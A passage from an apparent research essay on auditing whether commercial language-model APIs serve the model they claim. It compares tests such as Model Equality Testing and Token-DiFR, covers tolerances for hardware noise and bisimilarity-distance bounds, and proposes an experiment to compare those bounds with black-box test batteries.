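Fang and colleagues tested harmless changes by varying the temperature, giving models roles such as customer support, and sometimes adding retrieved documents to the prompt. Model Equality Testing raised 29 false alarms in 30 trials, while KBF raised none and still detected all 60 swaps. Most of the 29 alarms probably reflected real differences, because these changes alter the output distribution. The alarms counted as false only because the auditor wanted to know whether the provider had swapped the model.

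One remedy is to list the acceptable versions. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial APIs, they flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed significantly from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version. This controls the false-positive rate whichever of the two versions the endpoint serves, but it makes the test less powerful.

Karvonen and colleagues set a tolerance from measurements instead. Their method, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and a verifier to use the same random seed. At each token, the verifier computes which token it would have chosen given the same preceding text and random numbers. If the provider's token is different, the score measures how far it fell short of the verifier's choice. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues pooled scores from several combinations of chips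 and software used honestly, and looked for scores that would be unusual even in that pool. The tolerance in the audit by Richter and colleagues serves a similar purpose.

With this tolerance, Token-DiFR could detect 4-bit weights in Llama 3.1 8B from a few hundred tokens. The tolerance had to be wider for a larger Qwen model, because its honest versions differed more from one another. When these versions were pooled, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could when the provider and verifier used matching hardware and software. The auditor also has to decide which versions count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left one implementation of the Qwen model out of their main pool because its deviations were about as large as those caused by compressing part of the model's working memory.

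Sharing a seed is also a step-by-step coupling, so the match rate gives an upper limit on the bisimilarity distance, though Karvonen and colleagues don't make this connection. If honest versions disagree on at most 2% of tokens at every position, the probability that they disagree anywhere in the first 10 tokens is at most 0.2, and so is their bisimilarity distance over those tokens. At 50 tokens the limit reaches 1 and is no longer useful.

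In principle, an auditor can use the triangle inequality to account for the noise floor. If an endpoint is 0.7 from the reference model, and every honest version is within 0.6 of it, then the endpoint is at least 0.1 from every honest version. If the endpoint is only 0.5 from the reference model, the auditor can't rule out that differences in hardware or software explain the distance.

### The missing comparison

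None of these experiments measured the bisimilarity distance between two language models and compared the resulting cap with the separation that a battery achieved. No 2026 study seems to have done so either, although several come close. Price and colleagues estimated total variation distance directly but didn't compare it with the success of a black-box battery. Abichandani and colleagues estimated a divergence only between runs of the same agent. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows how to use sampled transitions to adjust a model of a random process and reduce its bisimulation distance from a reference process. This could eventually help researchers train one model to match another. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) tests whether a black-box model's outputs match a known distribution, but that distribution comes from a weighted automaton, a much simpler system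 than a language model, and the test uses total variation distance.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run with open models. Researchers could fine-tune a model, estimate both distances between the original and fine-tuned versions from their token probabilities on a set of prompts, and run Model Equality Testing or the rank-based test on the same prompts. They would need to serve both versions with the same software and hardware, or the noise floor could dominate the result.

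They would also need a small battery. With 250 responses, the cap exceeds 0.99 once the average distance per response is above about 0.018, so almost any result would be consistent with it. A battery of 10 one-token responses would work better. If the average bisimilarity distance were 0.02, the cap would be about 0.18, low enough to show how close real tests come to it. Repeating the experiment with longer responses, for which the bisimilarity and total variation distances can differ, would then show how much of the gap between the cap and the tests comes from using the bisimilarity distance and how much from the tests themselves.
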